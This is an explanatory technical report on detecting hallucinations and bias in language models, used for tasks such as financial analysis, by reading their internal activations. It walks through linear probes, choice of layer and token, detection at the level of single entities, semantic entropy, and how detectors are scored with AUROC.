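# Detecting bias and hallucination in language models from their internal activations

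## What activations are, and what counts as hallucination and bias

A large language model is a program that predicts what text follows its input. Financial firms increasingly use these models to answer questions about company filings, assess loan applications and compare investments. This is risky because the models sometimes hallucinate or show bias. A model hallucinates when it states as fact something that is false or that the document it was given does not support. It shows bias when its output changes because of something that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's name.

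While producing an answer, a language model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record. This report covers research on whether activations predict false or unfair outputs, and whether they do so better than the output itself, which is the obvious place to look.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user gives a language model an extract from an annual report showing revenue of $400 million in 2023 and $460 million in 2024, and asks by what percentage revenue grew. The right answer is 15%.

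The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector (a list of numbers). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of open models from Meta. The smallest has 8 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and vectors of 4,096 numbers each. These vectors pass through 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to each token's vector, and the running total at each token is called the residual stream.

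Each layer makes two additions. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the vector $x_i$ at token $i$ changes like this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads (32 per layer in this Llama model). A head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mix of their information. This is how the figures 400 and 460 can reach the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which handles one token at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a kind of memory in which each of its units (14,336 in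 the Llama model) adds a stored vector to the stream when some pattern is present in the incoming vector. These blocks seem to store much of what a model retained from training, such as which company makes which product.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For example, "15" might get 0.7 and "13" might get 0.2 (dividing by the wrong year gives 13%). The model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again to produce the next token.

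"Activation" can mean any of the vectors a model computes between its input and its output. Some papers use "hidden state" or "representation" instead. When the model processes a 1,000-token prompt to produce the one token the user sees, the residual stream vectors after all 32 layers together contain about 131 million numbers.

### Two kinds of hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements and blame training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Newer models still hallucinate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist, and found rates from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in a comparable test of 2024 models scored 3.59%.

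An answer can be incorrect by either of two standards. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates factuality, meaning agreement with the real world, from faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source text. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the company in the example later corrects its 2024 revenue to $440 million. A model that answers 15% from the old report is faithful but factually wrong. If it instead answers 10% from memory, the answer is factually correct, but the report does not support it, and an analyst who has to trace every figure to a page would still count it as a failure.

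Not everyone counts the first kind as hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve the word for output that conflicts with the prompt (intrinsic) or with the training data (extrinsic). By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A model that describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed is hallucinating. The distinction matters in practice because fresh information can correct an outdated answer, but a model asked about something that doesn't exist should decline to answer. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, however, so most experiments grade output against the truth or the supplied document. The definition of hallucination has also changed several times, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination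 Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) documents. Two "hallucination detectors" may therefore have been trained on quite different labels.

The standard measurement compares each answer with a gold answer, which a person has already established as correct. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did this for FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about the filings of large US companies. A program extracts the final number from each answer and accepts it if it lies within 2% of the gold answer. If the gold answer is 15, for example, 14.8 passes and 13 fails. The program also tries rescaling by factors of 100 and 1,000, because 15% and 0.15 are the same answer, but it always rejects a wrong sign. Wang estimates that 4–6% of the resulting labels are still wrong, even though the task is this mechanical.

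A deployed system has no reference answer to check against. The usual substitute is resampling, which means asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, on the theory that they vary more when the model is guessing. Answers need to match in meaning, not wording ("10 cents" and "$0.10" should count as the same), so free text requires a test of equivalence. A substitute that takes less compute is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it produced. Neither method reads activations, so a method that does has to outperform both to justify the extra work.

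### Three kinds of bias

Researchers measure bias from a model's outputs by changing only one input detail that should not matter and comparing the results. This detail may be a demographic group, the firm or asset under discussion, or the order of the options.

In *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) tested five finance-specific models for demographic bias. They built 125,161 pairs of original and altered sentences by applying a list of word swaps ("he" for "she", "American" for "Chinese") to 16,969 sentences from a US financial news dataset. Each model labelled the tone of both sentences in a pair as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted any change of label as bias.

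| Model | Body | Gender | Race | All single changes | All double changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA | 9.23% | 2.77% | 3.25% | 3.99% | 3.23% |
| FinGPT | 5.39% | 6.10% | 6.13% | 6.05% | 5.97% |
| FinBERT | 1.89% | 0.69% | 0.25% | 0.58% | 0.75% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.75% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.75% |

The first two are generative models with 7 billion parameters, and the others are small classifiers. Changing a single attribute exposed bias in 0.58% to 6.05% of pairs. Changing two at once did not raise the rates much, but in four of the five models, about 30% of the resulting flips had not appeared when either attribute was changed alone. In FinMA, the figure was only 4%.

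These percentages need careful interpretation. Some swaps, such as "CEO" for "Assistant" and "man" for "autistic man", change more than a group label, and swapping "Chinese" for "American" in a news item about trade changes the facts. Hadj Kacem and colleagues compare the flip rate with an ideal of zero, not with the rate at which a harmless rewording flips the label, so some of the 6% may reflect instability rather than bias. DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa have different architectures but flip on exactly the same pairs, which is odd enough to warrant rechecking before counting them as separate evidence.

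Because flips are so rare, most tests find none. To reduce this wasted effort, the study ranked the pairs by how far DistilRoBERTa's probabilities moved, whether or not its label changed. The top 20% of that ranking contained 73% of FinMA's flips, but the ranking barely helped to find FinGPT's.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested for bias in something closer to an actual decision than tone labels, using 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Four open models saw each application twice, once with the figures for its own neighbourhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and once with those for a majority-White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B denied the first version more often in every state and group, by as much as 20.6 percentage points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.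 Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions. But among applications it denied in both versions, it cited more reasons against the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons, a difference that a check of approval rates alone would have missed. *MortarBench* (2026) found a similar effect from names. When it inserted deposits into bank statements and varied only the payer's name, non-English names led models to classify the money as possibly foreign in 74% of cases.

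Bias by firm or asset is harder to identify, because firms really do differ. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by balancing the evidence. For each of 427 large US stocks, it gave six models equal numbers of arguments to buy and to sell, each predicting a 5% price move, and asked for a decision ten times with the arguments in random order. The preference score is the absolute difference between the buy and sell counts, divided by ten. Llama4-Scout scored 0.96 on energy stocks and 0.75 on consumer staples. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest companies and 0.67 on the smallest. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 in every sector. Choosing at random would score about 0.25 on average, because ten coin flips seldom split evenly, so GPT-4.1's preferences are weaker than its scores suggest. Preferences also depend on the question. *Auditing Asset-Specific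 Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models ranked Bitcoin fifth of eight assets as "reliable money", but high when the prompt described a crisis with capital controls.

The effect of the order in which options appear is the clearest example of bias, because few people would argue that order should affect the answer. In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 models which of two companies was the better investment, then swapped the order of the names. They used 18 technology and media firms and ten types of question. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, moving a company from second place to first typically raised its chance of being chosen by 62 to 83 percentage points, depending on the question. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the shift was close to zero for most questions but 28 points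 for questions about risk.

### Why look inside the model

Output tests miss errors that a model makes consistently. If the model in the revenue example always divides by the wrong year, every resample gives 13% and the answers agree perfectly. Wang found that when all eight resampled answers to a FinQA question matched the original, the answer was still wrong 15–23% of the time, depending on the model. An internal signal might help catch such errors. In one example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model repeated the same wrong answer to a mathematics question while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. More generally, the activations hold at least as much information as the output, because the model computes its probabilities from them. Whether a detector can extract any additional information has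 to be tested.

When a bias test finds a model fair, that result holds only for the conditions tested. The larger Qwen model above showed no typical shift on questions about growth, but when Dimino and colleagues told it to act as a conservative adviser, its answers to the same questions shifted 49 points towards whichever company came second. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models that looked fair in simple hiring tests developed gaps of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. No auditor can try every prompt, but activations might reveal a dependence on race or gender before anyone finds a prompt that triggers it.

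There are two ways to use activations, which Tatsat and Shater (2025) call observation and intervention in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of these methods for finance. Observation means recording the activations and checking whether some pattern in them correlates with wrong answers. The correlation doesn't show that the pattern causes the errors, since it might only reflect long questions, which happen to be harder. Intervention tests causation by changing an activation while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes too. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) needed intervention in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* because their models approved mortgage applicants with Black- and White-associated names at near-equal rates, while the activations for the two groups diverged. They added the difference back in and showed that it could flip decisions.

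A correlation is enough for deciding which answers to double-check, provided that it holds on new questions. A claim that a model uses race needs the causal test. Even then, making a large artificial change to an activation shows how it can affect a decision, not how it normally does.

Either way, one needs access to the model's internals, which is possible with open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral because anyone can download and run them. A customer who uses a closed model through an API (a connection to the provider's servers) gets back text and sometimes a few token probabilities, but not the activations, which only the provider can read.

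### Scoring a detector

Most detectors in this field give each answer a suspicion score, and a few standard measures describe how good the scores are. Suppose a detector has scored six answers, two of which are wrong.

| Answer | Suspicion score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.7 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.3 | right |
| F | 0.1 | right |

Prevalence is the share of answers that are wrong, here two in six, or 33%. To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold. If a bank flags every answer scoring above 0.5 for review, it flags A, B and C. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which is two in three. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, which is two in two. Raising the threshold to 0.85 flags only A, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%.

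AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The two wrong answers, A and C, and the four right answers make eight pairs. A scores higher than all four right answers, and C scores higher than all of them except B, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

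AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but precision does. If the set contained ten copies of each right answer, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but precision at the 0.5 threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/6.

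## Linear probes that predict whether an answer is wrong

The most common way to detect wrong answers from activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation vector and returns the probability that the answer is wrong. The probe learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Training the probe does not change the language model.

### How to train a probe

Building a linear probe starts with a few thousand questions that have known answers. The model answers each one, and each answer is labeled 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For example, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) used answers to 10,000 trivia questions for training and another 17,944 for testing.

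Next, the researcher chooses a layer and a token, such as layer 16 and the last token of the answer. Running the model on the question and answer produces a residual stream vector at that layer and token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vector has 4,096 numbers, which form one row of the dataset together with the answer's label.

The third step is to fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no label:

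$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe is linear because it only takes a weighted sum, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ then turns into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right] + \frac{1}{2C} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

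The sum runs over the training answers, with labels $y_i$, and grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and only a few thousand examples can fit chance patterns in the training set that do not appear in new data. A smaller $C$ means a heavier penalty. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, raised the average AUROC of their probes from 0.935 to 0.957 just by lowering $C$ from 1, the default in a popular software library, to 0.001.

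The trained probe then scores answers to questions that were not in its training set. Two answers to the same question often have similar activations, so a probe tested on questions from the training set could do well by matching the answers to its training examples.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and there were six labelled answers to learn from.

| Answer | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Truth | $w \cdot h + b$ | $p$ |
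|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | wrong | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0 | wrong | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 1 | wrong | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | right | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 0 | right | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The last two columns assume that the fitted values are $w = (1, -1, 0)$ and $b = -1.5$. A new answer with the activation (6, 4, 2) would score 6 − 4 − 1.5 = 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, so the probe would give a 62% chance of an error.

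The second number, $h_2$, averages 2 among both the wrong and the right answers, so it is useless as a detector by itself. But it rises and falls with $h_1$, perhaps because both depend on the topic of the question, so subtracting it from $h_1$ removes variation unrelated to errors. Ranking the answers by $h_1$ alone puts one wrong answer (A) below one right answer (F), for an AUROC of 8/9 (0.889). Using $h_1 - h_2$ instead raises the AUROC to a perfect 1.0.

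### From true sentences to a model's own answers

Researchers first applied this method to sentences prepared by people or programs, rather than to a model's own answers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorising facts about a topic. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT-6.7B with a few examples and asking it to judge the statements gave 54%.

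The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, because the classifier called too many sentences true. The AUROC was better, at up to 0.76, and accuracy rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to choose a stricter threshold. A probe can therefore rank new answers fairly well even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

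In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that truth often corresponds to a single direction in the activations, at least for simple statements and larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, linear probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The probes did not simply measure how likely the text was. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the likely statements tend to be false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

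Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler probe than logistic regression, one that needs no fitting. Its weights are the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. The two methods classified about equally well in the larger models but could find different directions. In the example above, the difference vector is (3, 0, 0), while the fitted weights are (1, −1, 0). To test which direction the model used, Marks and Tegmark added each one to the activations of false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the difference vector moved the model's verdict 77% of the way from "false" to "true", while the logistic regression weights moved it only 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two were almost equal (58% and 55%). The weights that best detect errors therefore do not always show which direction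 most affects the output.

### Choosing a layer

A recent experiment gives an idea of how high the scores can go and where in the model they peak. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that they fit on an 8 GB graphics card. There were 400 items from each of four benchmarks:

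- TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions
- HaluEval-QA, which supplies a passage along with each question
- FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia
- a synthetic set of statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets

The benchmarks supplied both the right and the wrong answers, which the models processed as input without generating any of their own. The table shows the AUROC of the best linear probe for each model, with the probe's layer in brackets.

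| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 (13) | 0.904 (16) | 0.915 (19) |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998 (15) | 0.998 (18) | 0.997 (19) |
| FEVER | 0.955 (17) | 0.960 (14) | 0.921 (20) |
| Synthetic | 1.000 (32) | 0.998 (18) | 1.000 (17) |

These numbers are probably somewhat too high. Each is the best of 29 or 33 results (one for each layer and one for the input vectors) on about 80 test items, and the 400 synthetic items come from only 78 facts. Resampling methods scored no higher than 0.541, but Aiersilan points out that the comparison is unfair to them. They measure how much the model's own answers to a question vary, which is a poor guide to whether a particular answer supplied by the benchmark is wrong.

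Excluding the synthetic set, where many layers tie near 1.0, probes worked best at layers 13 to 18 in Llama and Mistral and 19 to 20 in Qwen. Other studies also find that probes work best between the middle and the end of the network. In Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, Mrykhin and Malykh typically got the best results at layers 19, 25 and 57, respectively. A plausible explanation is that early layers are still processing the meaning of the words, while the last layers mainly prepare the prediction of the next token.

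Choosing a poor layer reduces performance only slightly. Lee and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer. They also trained separate probes on the five layers that did best in cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data) and averaged their predictions, which gave 0.954. Averaging over every layer gave 0.944. The main benefit of averaging is not having to know the best layer in advance.

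### Choosing a token

The choice of token can matter much more. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models write answers of any length to questions from ten datasets, and trained probes at different points in the text. The probes worked best at the "exact answer token", the part of the answer that determines whether it is correct. In "Revenue grew by 15%, a strong result for the year", that token is "15". The table shows AUROC for one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

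| Where the score comes from | Trivia questions | Pronoun puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest output score within the exact answer (no probe) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

By the last token, the model may have written several sentences about something else. But finding the exact answer takes extra work, and Orgad and colleagues used a second prompt to a language model to extract it. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes a detector that avoids this step by learning to pick out the most informative tokens while learning to classify them.

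A probe at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so a firm can use it to send risky questions to a person instead of letting the model answer. The score can reflect only the question, so it is the same for every answer the model might write, right or wrong. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) traced such predictions to individual words in the question and found that unfamiliar names and other key terms had the most influence. An early probe may therefore work partly by detecting names that are unfamiliar to the model.

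Orgad and colleagues also found that probes were weaker at detecting confident errors, which resampling misses. They asked each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to recognise different patterns of response. The probes were good at identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). However, using a probe to choose among the 30 answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer that the model's usual way of choosing tokens did not use.

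### Why simple probes are hard to beat

Many researchers have tried to improve on linear probes with more complex designs, such as neural networks that combine activations from several layers. Lee and colleagues tested whether the extra complexity was worthwhile, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets of right and wrong answers, again supplied by the benchmarks.

Picture each activation as a point in a space with about 4,000 dimensions. The right answers form one cloud of points and the wrong answers form another. The clouds could differ in complicated ways. One might be wider than the other, for example, or wrap around it, and then a flat boundary between them would work badly. Instead, the clouds turned out to have nearly the same shape, with one shifted relative to the other. The shift is the difference vector

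$$\delta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of a group. Scoring answers only by how far they lie along $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a regularised logistic regression on all the dimensions.

Most of the gap between these two results comes from the effect in the three-number example, where subtracting $h_2$ made the errors easier to see. If the clouds have the same bell-shaped form, the best linear weights are

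$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, records how the numbers vary together within each cloud. With 4,000 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand answers. Lee and colleagues used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, and the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.920. That closes 73% of the gap using only the two averages and the shared shape of the clouds.

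They also removed $\delta$ from every activation, and the AUROC dropped to 0.499, which is chance. This drop doesn't show that the original signal was a simple shift, because a linear probe would fail on any dataset after this step. Removing $\delta$ makes the averages of the two groups equal, and the best-fitting logistic regression then has all its weights at zero.

The comparison with non-linear probes is better evidence, because these could exploit any differences in shape. A neural network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 AUROC of the linear probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues also tried a range of more complicated designs, and none beat logistic regression. Aiersilan found that using a neural network never changed the AUROC by more than 0.01. If the two clouds differ mainly by a shift, a more flexible probe gains little and can fit noise more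 easily.

Lee and colleagues restrict this conclusion to paired examples, in which the model reads a right and a wrong answer supplied by a benchmark. They also ran a small test on 817 answers that a Qwen model had written itself. The $\delta$ computed from supplied answers gave an AUROC of 0.477 on these, no better than guessing, and the $\delta$ computed from the model's own answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction. One possible reason is that the model often assigns low probability to a benchmark's wrong answers, whereas it wrote its own wrong answers because it assigned them high probability.

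The direction also depends on the kind of question. Two halves of TruthfulQA with different subject categories had similar difference vectors, with a cosine of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Between datasets, the average cosine was only 0.12. Even after Lee and colleagues used 500 labelled examples from a new dataset to adapt a probe, its AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset from the start. Orgad and colleagues had also found that, for model-written answers, probes moved to a different dataset rarely did better than the output probabilities. A bank that wants to probe answers about company filings would therefore probably need labelled answers about filings.

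### Probes on answers the model wrote

Mrykhin and Malykh used only model-written answers. Their method inserts a few extra vectors that don't correspond to any words into the model's input, usually before the question. Training adjusts these vectors together with the probe's weights, but not the model's weights, so that the activations at the chosen layer separate right from wrong answers more clearly. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe, followed by that of the new method.

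| Questions | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.755 → 0.868 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.704 → 0.783 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.514 → 0.519 | 0.700 → 0.734 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

The ordinary probes score between 0.51 and 0.82, well below the 0.90 or more that is typical for supplied answers. The extra vectors clearly helped in eight of the nine cases. Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline, since the ordinary probes used $C = 1$, the setting that lowered Lee and colleagues' scores by about 0.02. If the effect is similar here, it could not explain the largest gains, which are around 0.1.

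The new method also worked before the model had answered, and in eight of nine cases it beat an ordinary probe that had access to the finished answer. Fitting a linear probe to stored activations is quick, but training the extra vectors took 85 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, and 27 hours for the largest model on mathematics. The vectors didn't work well on new datasets either. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, using a different model, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63.

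All these probes need labels, and long or open-ended answers take a lot of work to check by hand. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) automated the checking in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They had Llama 2 7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that could not be answered from the passage. They produced one set of labels with rules that looked in the text for the reference answer or a sentence with a similar meaning. For training, they used labels from a second language model, which judged whether the passage supported the answer. These checks are needed only during training, because the finished probe uses only activations.

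Five probes were trained on 10,500 answers and tested on another 5,000. The simplest averaged the activations over all layers and tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.744. Averaging over tokens but keeping the layers separate gave 0.807. The best, a small transformer that combined the tokens within each layer and then combined the layers, reached 0.858. It added about 4 milliseconds to an answer that took 4.3 seconds to generate.

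Salehmohamed and colleagues did not test a regularised linear probe at a single well-chosen token, so their apparent evidence for complex probes may only show that averaging weakens the signal. That would fit what Orgad's group found about the exact answer token. The scores also measure agreement with the judge model, including its mistakes, so a probe could raise its score by learning to reproduce the judge's errors.

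### A score for every token

A single score is not much help when a long answer is mostly right but includes a few invented statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. They trained the probes to find invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have a clear beginning and end in the text. A false claim about real entities, such as naming the wrong person as head of a real company, is harder to match to particular tokens.

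Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each entity by searching the web and marking whether it found support. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 84%. In a separate test with errors inserted into Wikipedia text, the process caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the correct entities. These labeling errors limit how well any probe can score.

The probe uses the same formula as before, applied to the activation $h_i$ of each token $i$, and an entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens. Training has to allow for the fact that a label covers the whole entity while the error may lie in one part of it. In a wrong date, for example, perhaps only the year is wrong. Writing BCE for the log loss from the start of this section, Obeso and colleagues minimised

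$$(1 - \omega) \sum_i \alpha_i \, \text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \text{BCE}\!\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

The first sum covers individual tokens, and the weights $\alpha_i$ make those inside entities count ten times as much as the rest. The second sum covers whole entities $s$ and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the probe's training from every token towards the highest-scoring token in each entity.

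On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best method that used only the output. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.92, below the 0.94 for the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how evenly they spread over possible next tokens. Reading activations is therefore most worthwhile for long text, where a low probability may only mean that there were many ways to phrase the next few words.

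Fine-tuning the model along with the probe, using low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to the model's weights), improved the long-answer result to 0.90. The adapters also change what the model writes unless training penalises such changes. With a suitable penalty, the smaller model kept nearly all of the improvement while its output stayed almost the same. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes beat linear ones at scoring individual tokens, so the case for linear probes may be weaker here than for paired answers.

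A linear probe with an AUROC of 0.87 still makes many mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 10% of genuine entities, it caught 65% of the invented ones. If one entity in ten were invented, 1,000 entities would produce about 65 correct flags and 90 false alarms. The researchers also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

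Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The reverse gap, for probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones, was less than 0.05. The larger gap is inconvenient for anyone monitoring long reports, because short answers are much cheaper to label.

One labelled dataset can serve several models, however. A probe for a Mistral model did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or a Llama model's. Probes could also detect errors in text that a different model had written, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. Mrykhin and Malykh found that larger models generally made better detectors, whichever model had written the answer. A firm could therefore partly work around the lack of access to a closed model by passing its answers through an open model and probing the open model's activations, though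 this would mean running a second model.

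## Scores that need no labelled errors

The probes in the previous section learn from thousands of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Specialised fields often lack such answers because an expert has to check each one. Several methods can score answers without this marking. Most sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers, or the activations behind them, differ. Another uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Choosing a threshold above which to flag answers still requires a few marked answers, but far fewer than training a probe.

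### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how evenly a model's answers spread over different meanings. It uses only the model's output, but it is a strong baseline and a source of training labels for probes.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and the entropy is

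$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose that seven of the ten answers put revenue growth at 15% and three put it at 13%. With natural logarithms,

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611$$

The score would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, 0.693 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.303 if they all had different meanings. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the score would still be 0.611 if seven answers were 13% and three were 15%. It measures how consistent in meaning the model's answers to a question are, not which answer is right.

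Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.691, and a logistic regression trained on hidden states and marked answers reached a surprisingly low 0.687. The regression used only the final hidden state, so a better choice of layer and token might have improved its score.

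The grouping step can go wrong too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave 1 October 1998 in some answers and only 1998 in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The same error could occur with questions about company filings if a model rounds a figure in some answers but not in others.

### Probes that predict the entropy

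Sampling five to ten extra answers multiplies the computation for each question by roughly the same factor. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled extra answers only during training. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from a single answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that kept the values in each group closest to that group's average. They then trained a logistic regression to predict "high" or "low" from the hidden state. This required no one to mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the finished probe needs only one pass through the model.

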